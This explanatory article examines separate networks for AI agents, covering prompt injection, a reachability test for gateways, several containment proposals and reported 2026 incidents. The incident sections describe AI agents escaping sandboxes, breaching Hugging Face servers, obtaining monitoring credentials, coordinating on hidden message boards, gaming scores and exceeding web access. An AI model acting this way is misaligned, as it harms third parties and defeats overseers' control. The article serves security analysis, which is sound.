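# Separate networks for AI agents: feasibility and security trade-offs

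## What is an agent-only network?

An agent-only network is a physical or virtual computer network that keeps AI agents' traffic separate from other traffic and limits what the agents can reach. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, rather than only producing text as a chatbot does. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long kept risky or valuable machines on separate networks. Supporters hope that an agent with few outside connections can do little damage if it makes a mistake or someone deceives it. Such an agent may also be of little use, and much of the debate is about how to balance security against usefulness.

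### How an agent reaches the world

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or writes a file.

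Their running example is a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A surrounding program, the runtime, sends the model the request, the user's location and descriptions of the available tools as text. The model replies with a call to the weather tool. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which can then call the spreadsheet tool. This repeats until the task is complete. The model never accesses the network directly. It acts only through tools that another program executes, so people can control an agent from outside without understanding what happens inside the model.

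A tool that uses an outside service normally needs a network connection and a credential, which is a password or digital key that proves the caller has permission. The credential needs its own protection, because blocking the agent's connection doesn't stop a thief who has copied the key from using it somewhere else. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, where an audit found twelve keys in a single agent's configuration file. Maiti moved the keys into a separate program beside each agent. That program adds the keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them.

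### Three meanings of a network for agents

Writers on the subject use similar phrases for arrangements that have little in common.

One kind of agent-only network is a separate route or interface to existing services that agents use and people do not. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this an agent channel and compare it to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router. A booking site could close its agent channel during an incident while human customers kept using the site. Other writers want separate access mainly to make things easier for agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each website serve one version of its content to people and another to agents, from the same address, with access allowed by default. The "agent internet" of the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) is likewise an open network where agents find and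 call one another's services. Neither proposal is a plan to confine agents, although the vocabulary might suggest it.

The second arrangement is a closed network, in which the agent can reach nothing by default. Sensitive systems sit in enclaves, groups of machines or services that admit only approved parties. The agent reaches them through gateways, which can allow, change, record or refuse whatever crosses them. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should need an explicit, revocable grant for each transfer, naming the destination, the type of data and the purpose. Maiti's design applies the same idea more modestly, giving each type of agent an allowlist of permitted destinations and refusing all others. The list for research and development agents has three entries. A closed network doesn't require new cables, since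 software rules on rented cloud machines can set the boundary.

The last is a replica internet, a closed set of imitation websites and services where developers train or test agents. An agent's mistakes there, such as buying the wrong ticket, do not affect real services, but the agent also cannot do real work for anyone.

These need to be distinguished because an argument for one may not support another. A separate lane leaves the ordinary entrance in place, and an agent that can operate a normal web page may keep using it. Chan and colleagues concede that people monitoring the channels may miss incidents if few agents use them. A closed network is supposed to have no ordinary entrance, but whether that is true depends on its connections.

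### The dangers that separation addresses

An outsider may manipulate an agent into acting against its user, an agent may harm other people's systems, and sensitive data may leak.

The last two can happen without an attacker. Tran and colleagues note that agents can exceed the scope of a request while operating as intended, and that they can overshare, for example when medical details appropriate in a health application end up with a restaurant-booking service. Anthropic also disclosed, in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on model testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that an outside partner had observed isolated cases of Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

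Manipulation and leakage often occur together. Maiti summarises a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 email records to a person with no right to see them. In US healthcare, the same event could be a breach that must be reported within 60 days under HIPAA, the federal law on health information.

Separation works better against damage and leaks than against manipulation. Damage and leaks both require a way out of the network, which separation can remove. Manipulation requires only that the agent read something an outsider wrote, and an agent that reads nothing from outside has few uses. A separated agent may therefore be as easy to deceive as any other, though deceiving it would do less harm.

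### Prompt injection

The usual form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which somebody places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, telling the system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line together in one text, and may follow the candidate's.

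The article's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database does not execute the text as a command. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because an LLM has no such separation and treats all its input as text to continue. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and that they should limit what a system can do when an attack succeeds. In June 2026 Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still considered the problem unresolved.

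Still, defenses have improved a good deal, though how much depends on the attacker. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. On an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 24% to 53% against most other developers' leading models. But Gray Swan also built a stronger automated attacker for coding tasks. Given 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, even with Anthropic's injection safeguards running. Anthropic considers this a stress test because the attacker had trained on those same 40 scenarios, an advantage real attackers lack. In the run without the injection safeguards, every successful attack came through an older model to which Anthropic's filters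 divert some requests.

An operator can reasonably conclude from these figures that injection against a well-defended agent will usually fail. That may be good enough for restaurant bookings, but not for systems where one success exposes thousands of records. The case for a barrier outside the model is strongest in those systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) goes further and argues that trustworthy AI-assisted science requires fixed enforcement rather than learned good behaviour. Even if fixed enforcement isn't necessary for every task, a rule that holds whether or not the model has been fooled is appealing.

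### The path condition

What such a rule requires of a network can be stated exactly. Draw every machine or service as a point. Draw an arrow from one point to another wherever the rules let the first send data to the second, so that a connection which carries requests out and answers back counts as two arrows. Call the agent *a*, the sensitive resource *s* and the set of gateways *W*. Then:

*Separation holds only if every path of arrows from* a *to* s *passes through at least one point in* W.

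To test whether a network separates the agent from the resource, one can delete the gateways and every arrow touching them from the drawing, then look for a route from *a* to *s*. If a route remains, the network does not separate them, however good the gateways are. The same test covers leaks if the route starts at the patient database or another store of secrets and ends at the outside world.

Tran and colleagues find the principle in Ethane, an earlier system for the central control of company networks. The main argument behind Ethane was that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. Fifty machines have 2,450 possible one-way connections, since each machine could send to the other 49, and a single wrong one can be enough to defeat the policy.

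A connection can look harmless and still undermine the separation. Suppose an office agent is supposed to reach the payroll server only through a gateway. The agent also saves its reports to a shared file store, and the payroll server collects files from that store every night. Each connection has a sensible purpose, and a different administrator may have approved each one. Together they form a path from the agent to the payroll server that bypasses the gateway.

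*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents whose designers looked for such routes. The agent's environment has no direct route outside and at most two exits: a relay that carries the agent's requests to the model, and a proxy, or gateway, that admits only approved web addresses. The designers also had to deal with two other routes through the company that supplied the model. One was storage on a shared account, where one test run could leave material for another. The other was the supplier's own web search and code execution, which run on the supplier's machines, so their traffic never passes through the proxy. With these routes open, the actual network would have failed the deletion test, although a drawing that showed only the agent, the proxy and the web would have passed it. The designers therefore built the relay to forward only requests for the model's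 output by default.

Meeting the condition is not sufficient, because a gateway that lets everything through also meets it. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* checks where a connection goes but cannot inspect what it carries, so approving an address allows access to everything the service at that address offers.

### A hospital agent

A hospital might use an agent to help monitor patients on long-term medicines. The agent would read patient records, order blood tests from an outside laboratory and look up drug guidance on the public web. In a closed network, it would reach the records, the laboratory and the web through a separate gateway for each.

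The important paths between the records, the laboratory and the web run through the agent, and it is hard to find one that has only a bad use. The agent sends a patient's details from the records to the laboratory in a test order, which is the purpose of the system, but it could send far more than the order needs. New guidance on the web can correctly prompt the agent to order a test, but an instruction hidden in a web page can prompt a false order. The agent can also search the web for a rare combination of medicines found in the records, but the search terms may reveal who the patient is.

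Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The hospital agent has all three. Willison advises users who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, which for the hospital would mean giving up part of the agent's job. Without the records, the agent does not know which patient needs a test. Without the laboratory connection, it can only draft orders for staff to send, which may be a sensible compromise but returns some work to people. Without the web, it relies on guidance the hospital has stored.

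Even giving that up would not remove untrusted text. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a similar agent for clinical documents, points out that patients' intake forms, messages and uploaded documents may also contain injected instructions. These arrive through the records, on the side of the drawing that seemed safe. David C recommends that when an LLM processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent that opened a patient's message would lose its access to other patients' records and its power to order tests. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits' January 2026 study of web browsers with built-in agents, similarly concedes that cutting an agent's tools off from the user's accounts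 is effective but removes much of the convenience that made people want the agent.

The hospital can narrow its agents' connections. According to the *Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, the software that links agents to health records typically grants broad access, although an agent that summarises one patient's cardiology history should see only the relevant part of that patient's record. A gateway could enforce this limit before the agent reads anything. The laboratory is a harder case because it needs patient data from the hospital to run the test. Tran and colleagues observe that a fixed connection rule can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one. An order containing the patient's entire history goes to the same permitted address as one containing only a name, a date of birth and the code for a blood test.

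## Who has proposed separating agents, and how do the proposals differ?

The hospital owns its agent, its patient records and the gateways between them, so it can set the boundary itself. An agent that books flights or buys advertising works mostly on systems that belong to other people, so someone else has to separate it. Published proposals assign that job to the service an agent visits, the designer of the market where agents trade, or the company that builds or tests the model. The proposals also address different dangers, from malicious messages that spread between agents to financial crashes.

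### Agent channels

Chan and colleagues put the boundary at the service. They point out that organisations already separate traffic for other reasons. Digital payment firms isolate the systems that handle cardholders' data, and some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks so that an intruder in one can't reach the others. Guest Wi-Fi is a closer match for separating agents because it restricts unfamiliar visitors, whereas payment firms and hospitals isolate valuable data.

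Anyone building a channel for agents has to decide how separate to make it. With the least separation, agents get their own software interface or protocol but share the internet with everybody else. With the most, they get dedicated infrastructure, such as a reserved block of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) or separate routing systems to carry their traffic. Reserved addresses might also serve as identifiers, since they would let a service recognise an agent by where it connects from.

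Whoever builds an agent channel must also get agents to use it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, tend to be unreliable. A service could instead look for visitors that work faster than people do, then monitor them more closely or offer them fewer functions. Chan and colleagues observe that this would amount to an agent channel even without a new interface. They also suggest encouraging agents to switch by keeping strict limits on the number of requests a visitor can make through the human pages and relaxing those limits on the agent channel.

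The incentive sorts agents by how much traffic they generate, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Suppose a travel site allows 60 requests an hour through its human pages and 6,000 through its agent channel. An agent that compares thousands of fares will move to the channel. An agent that needs twenty requests to book one ticket gains nothing by moving, and an agent whose operator wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to stay on the human pages.

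Chan and colleagues list five functions for a channel:

- **Monitoring.** Separate transaction data would help people understand what large volumes of agent activity do to the economy.
- **Managing incidents.** Closing the channel could slow a worm, here a piece of text or an image that spreads from agent to agent.
- **Agent-specific rules.** The channel could carry its own rules on reversing unintended actions or handling sensitive data.
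- **A smaller attack surface.** On a web page for human eyes, a change that no person would notice can hide an injected instruction. An interface for agents offers fewer hiding places, although injection through ordinary text would remain possible.
- **Support for identifiers.** A service can demand an agent ID from every visitor on a channel that only agents use. It cannot easily do so on a route that agents share with ordinary programs, which have no such IDs.

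Some of these benefits depend on wide use much more than others. A cleaner interface protects each agent that uses it, even if no others do. But closing the channel in an emergency stops only the agents that use it. If 70% of a site's agents use the channel, the other 30% will keep working on the human pages, where the worm may keep spreading.

Chan and colleagues also consider the opposite problem, that programs other than agents may enter the channel. They think this matters less, since the channel's rules would apply to those programs too. A harder problem is that the line between an agent and ordinary software isn't clear, since an agent can write a program and have it visit in the agent's place. Chan and colleagues leave open whether separation is possible, or even desirable, for functions such as email that ordinary software interfaces already provide.

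They describe the adoption of channels as time-sensitive. When they wrote, agents struggled with pages meant for people, so a service could attract them with a channel that was easier to use. The browser agents that Anthropic and Trail of Bits have since tested can operate ordinary pages, so convenience alone may no longer be enough. A large service can instead require agents to use a channel. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, on its *Security & scams* page, cites a report in The Information that Google will require agents to use a special protocol for Gmail and its Workspace office software from February 2027, ending their access through the interface that traditional software uses. Business customers and developers have objected.

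### Sandbox economies

A channel separates agents from people at one service at a time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) focuses more on the effects of trade among agents. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. "Sandbox" has a looser meaning here than in computer security, because such an economy need not confine any program to a restricted machine.

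In one of their examples, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their personal agents negotiate through a third agent that handles the booking. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The agent that gave way can later spend the money on a request that its user cares about more.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish a sandbox economy's origin from its *permeability*, the extent to which developments inside and outside it can influence each other. Somebody might deliberately build an almost sealed market to experiment safely with agents. At the other extreme, an unplanned economy with no effective boundary is just agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards something like this, a large and permeable agent economy that came about by accident.

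They want a boundary mainly to prevent contagion. They cite the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. Agents that negotiate over housing, transport and computing power could produce similar spirals in many more markets, too fast for people to step in, so guardrails would have to be in place beforehand.

Rules restricting which transactions cross the boundary would make it less permeable. A separate agent currency would also help insulate outside prices from rapid trading inside, provided that somebody controlled its exchange for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight. The greater the share of all economic activity that passes through the sandbox, the harder it is to insulate everyone else. The proposal is for a partial seal, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless" when agents must eventually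 deal with people and ordinary businesses.

Permeability in this sense covers more than network connections. Suppose a company holds a tenth of its assets in agent currency, and the currency loses 80% of its value. The company has lost 8% of its assets and may cut jobs or delay paying its suppliers, although no agent has sent a message out of the sandbox. The losses would still spread outside even if every network path ran through a gateway, as the path condition requires. Preventing that would require limits on how much people and companies can hold inside the sandbox.

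It is less clear who would set the permeability. Tomašev and colleagues call it "the critical and controllable design variable", but they also describe it as a collective property that no single actor controls. A bank that keeps its own agents behind a strict boundary gains little safety if its competitors connect theirs without restrictions, and it may lose business to them. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem and expect decisions to differ by sector, with higher-risk sectors perhaps requiring agents to pass through an impermeable sandbox first. That would probably leave the decision to sector regulators, who can bind all competitors at once. Where a market crosses borders, several regulators would have to agree.

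### A market with guarded exits

Three months later, much of the same team proposed a stricter boundary to address a different danger. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, might emerge from many lesser agents working together. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build such a system and can test it. In the paper's example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses them, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial report that none of the others could have produced. If enough agents combined enough skills this way, the group could become generally capable without anyone having tested it as a group.

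The proposed agent market would be separate from the open internet, real-world financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web. People would check code, payments and messages before any of them took effect outside the market. The market would also have internal barriers. An agent in the section that runs code could call one in the section that holds data only through a monitored gateway, which would deliberately make such requests difficult.

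The authors say that full insulation would protect best but would make the market less economically realistic. They prefer a permeable version in which every input and output is defined and monitored and can be blocked. They call the remaining conflict the *leakage problem*. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every connection that lets it do so could also let something harmful out.

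Chan and colleagues write that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. The leakage problem is a fair test of this general argument for separation. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on whether its useful connections are also the dangerous ones. An agent that summarises a company's internal documents doesn't need a payment system, so cutting it off from payments barely affects its work. But the connections the hospital agent uses to order tests are often both useful and dangerous, so whatever inspects each order has to decide whether to allow it.

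In the proposed market, a person often reviews the actions that agents propose to take outside it. If each decision took two minutes, a thousand agents that each proposed one outside action an hour would need 34 reviewers working without a break. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

This is partly why they surround the market's design with other layers of defence: minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and regulation. They note that layers help most when their failures have unrelated causes. Suppose a gateway and a human reviewer each miss one harmful action in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if every action that gets past the gateway also gets past the reviewer. An agent that can write a convincing false explanation for its actions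 might well get past both.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists publicly asked for a much simpler kind of separation. Press accounts made the request sound sweeping. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the scientists wanted AI systems kept off the internet "until they're proven safe". CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that they called on developers to completely isolate models with cyber capabilities.

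The text itself, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), is more limited. It responds to incidents in which models got out of poorly secured test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The signatories say that one can read these incidents as evidence for alignment research, the effort to make models behave as intended, or as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They conclude that both better alignment and stronger sandboxes are necessary, and make these demands:

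- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment. They should "initially default to airgapping" these models, which means giving them no network connection to the outside.
- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that standardises best practice for alignment and for forms of containment that, unlike an air gap, allow connections such as internet access. The body should also record and track containment failures.
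- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports must eventually become public.

The air gap is a starting point, and much of the proposed body's work would be to establish when and how to relax it. The signatories do not set a test of proven safety that would end the isolation. For internet-connected models in general, they ask only for a balance between what a containment system permits and people's limited ability to predict what a model will do. They clearly expect many models to stay online.

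The scope is still uncertain, because the recommendations give no threshold for "cyber-capable". Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, took the term to mean capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so the term could cover most models that are good at programming. The word "deploy" is also a problem, because a company cannot keep a model off every network and also sell access to it online. The demand is easiest to meet if "initially" refers to development and testing before release, but the letter doesn't say so.

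The letter's published list has 420 signatories, from 34 countries by Reuters' count. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and prominent security researchers such as Dan Boneh of Stanford University, David Basin of ETH Zurich and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University. CNN Chile also names Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, told the news site BetaKit that the drafters had talked to people in both the AI and security communities (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Having so many security specialists among the signatories gives the letter some weight, since its main request depends on a judgement about containment, which is their subject.

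Reuters reported two dissenting views alongside the letter, though neither was a direct reply to it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said the previous Friday that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

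If engineers failed to contain the models, as LeCun argues, the obvious remedy is better containment, and an air gap is a crude but effective form of it. None of the letter's three demands depends on believing that AI threatens human existence. LeCun's diagnosis does weaken the case for a new international institution, since companies might fix ordinary engineering mistakes themselves. Virkkunen also objects more to the institution than to the air gap.

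Reuters reported that the scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate. A month earlier, six large AI and chip companies had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism. Compulsory reporting would go further than that accord, but a government would have to compel the companies, and the letter does not name one. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" with a wider remit, including regulating the release of models.

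### One web for people and agents

*Towards an Agent-First Web* makes the opposite complaint, that the web already shuts agents out too often. Its central principle is a *presumption of access*, that an agent acting for a person should be able to go wherever that person could. A site that receives too many requests from an agent should slow the agent down instead of blocking it.

The proposed mechanism uses the web's existing protocol, HTTP. When a browser requests a page, it sends short lines of information about itself, called headers. An agent would send additional headers stating what it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. The site would use these headers to choose which of its two versions to return. Each site would also publish its terms in a file called agents.txt, which would replace robots.txt, a 1994 convention that relies on automated visitors to comply voluntarily.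 Publishers could add the agent version gradually and, according to the paper, would eventually write for agents first.

Technically, this is close to the shallow kind of agent channel, since both give agents their own interface. They differ mostly in their defaults. Chan and colleagues would tighten limits on the human route to push agents towards a channel that the service can close. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes limiting agents instead of closing any channel.

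The case for presumed access depends on the agent standing in for a person. But according to the paper, websites could be open to people because they could assume that a visitor was one individual, worked at human speed, wanted the content for personal use and was socially and legally accountable. Websites can't assume these things about agents. A rate limit can hold an agent to human speed. A header that names the user helps with accountability only if the site can verify it.

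Prompt injection is a more serious problem for the stand-in argument. An agent that has read a hostile page may follow an attacker's instructions while still acting in its user's name, and a site that gives the agent all of the user's rights then gives them to the attacker. This does little harm if the agent is reading a public timetable, but it could let the attacker empty the user's bank account. The argument is therefore much stronger for access to public information than for access to private accounts and payments.

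The evidence that agents face exclusion is also less direct than the paper suggests. The paper cites Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic and in July 2025 began blocking AI crawlers that lacked explicit permission. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back to a site. But crawlers collect pages in bulk, so the figures are weak evidence of how sites treat an agent acting for one user. They do show why a publisher might block automated visitors for reasons unrelated to security, since such visitors use the content without bringing an audience. The paper proposes a subscription that charges agents by the amount of text they consume, alongside a free tier with rate limits. Payment could persuade a publisher concerned about income, but it would not address a bank's concern about theft.

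Like agent channels, the proposal to serve two versions of a page involves a trade-off. The agent no longer has to interpret a visually cluttered page, which removes some places to hide injected instructions. But a person who opens the same address to check the agent's work may see something different from what the agent read.

Presumed access is still compatible with a closed network, because a website's owner decides whether to let an agent in, while the agent's operator decides which sites it may reach. The hospital could restrict its agent to three destinations even if every site on the web admitted it. A site's owner could also presume access on ordinary days and switch off the site's agent version while a worm was spreading. The two sides of the debate actually disagree about how services should handle unknown agents.

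| Proposal | What it separates | From what | Who draws the boundary | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent channel (Chan and colleagues) | Agents' traffic to a service | Other traffic to the same service | The service | Incidents that spread among agents; unreliable or unaccountable agents |
| Sandbox economy (*Virtual Agent Economies*) | Markets in which agents trade, perhaps with their own currency | The human economy, to a chosen degree | Many actors together, probably sector by sector | Financial instability that spreads to people |
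| Insulated agent market (*Distributional AGI Safety*) | An agent market, and its sections from one another | The open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure | The market's designers, with outside oversight | Dangerous abilities that emerge from a group of agents |
| Initial air gap (*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*) | Cyber-capable models | All outside networks, at first | Organisations that develop, deploy or test them, later following an international body's standards | Models that compromise outside systems |
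| Shared web (*Towards an Agent-First Web*) | Only the version of the content: one for people, one for agents | Nothing at network level | Each website | Exclusion of agents and of the people they act for |

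## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

The scientists who asked for an initial air gap in October 2026 were responding to incidents earlier that year. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's servers during a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also entered real systems during pre-release testing. An agent-only network would need the same kinds of protection that failed or were missing in these incidents, including sandboxes, restricted connections and monitoring.

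### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. A sandbox was supposed to keep each agent off the internet and away from the other agents. The most active model was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, because the company wanted to measure what it could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

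- **12 May.** During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. This was the first entry on what became a message board.
- **26 May.** An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access late that month.
- **4 to 8 July.** Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July, agents had started a new board and regained internet access.
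- **11 and 12 July.** Agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and widened their access there.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 to 21 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement the day after.

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on this list. Hugging Face was quicker, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised whose agents they were.

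The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Access to those credentials is worrying for anyone designing a closed network, because a monitoring tool is less reliable if the agents it monitors can get its credentials.

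OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

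Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to improve their scores. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they had got their answers.

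The number of agents also made a failure more likely. If each of 30,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95%. A message board would then let the others use the same way out. A sandbox that looks safe in a few hundred trials may therefore be inadequate for a large fleet.

The outside investigation covered only a period that OpenAI chose, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small falsifications that the agents themselves had introduced. The counts are probably good estimates, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of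 the whole incident to the same standard.

### A wiki as a message board

On 4 September, four researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by a second group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look up information on the web, and their environment was meant to prevent them from writing to it, but they posted on public sites to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

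*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes about two months of agent activity, most of it on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that anyone could edit. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, the agents tried to continue elsewhere.

It is unclear when OpenAI noticed. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, which suggests that staff had found it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), but did not say in its statement when it had discovered the activity.

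The wiki incident did much less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is more relevant to ordinary agents because reading the web is one of the most common things people want an agent to do. The agents used a connection intended for reading to send each other messages through a site whose volunteers had not agreed to this.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

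A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. It missed the fourth, which happened in January but only became known in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but the first search shows that a review can easily miss important records.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

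Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder incidents. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

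In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A single form submission looks like normal web traffic, so it is harder to notice than an attack involving hundreds of agents.

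### Poor security or more capable models?

Much in the companies' own reports supports Yann LeCun's view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests and paused training once it discovered the message board.

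Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think stronger controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. They also rebuilt their message board almost as soon as OpenAI removed it. When their connection failed, they looked for another, whereas an ordinary program would have stopped.

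The way to separate the explanations is to change either the model or the security while keeping everything else the same.

| Experiment | Result expected if poor security was decisive | Result expected if ability and persistence were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Put older, weaker models in the original sandbox | Many of them also get out | They stay inside |
| Put the same model in a well-configured, monitored sandbox | It stays inside or a monitor stops it early | It still gets out |
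| Give the same model only solvable tasks in the original sandbox | It still gets out about as often | It gets out less often, if persistence on impossible tasks was the main driver |
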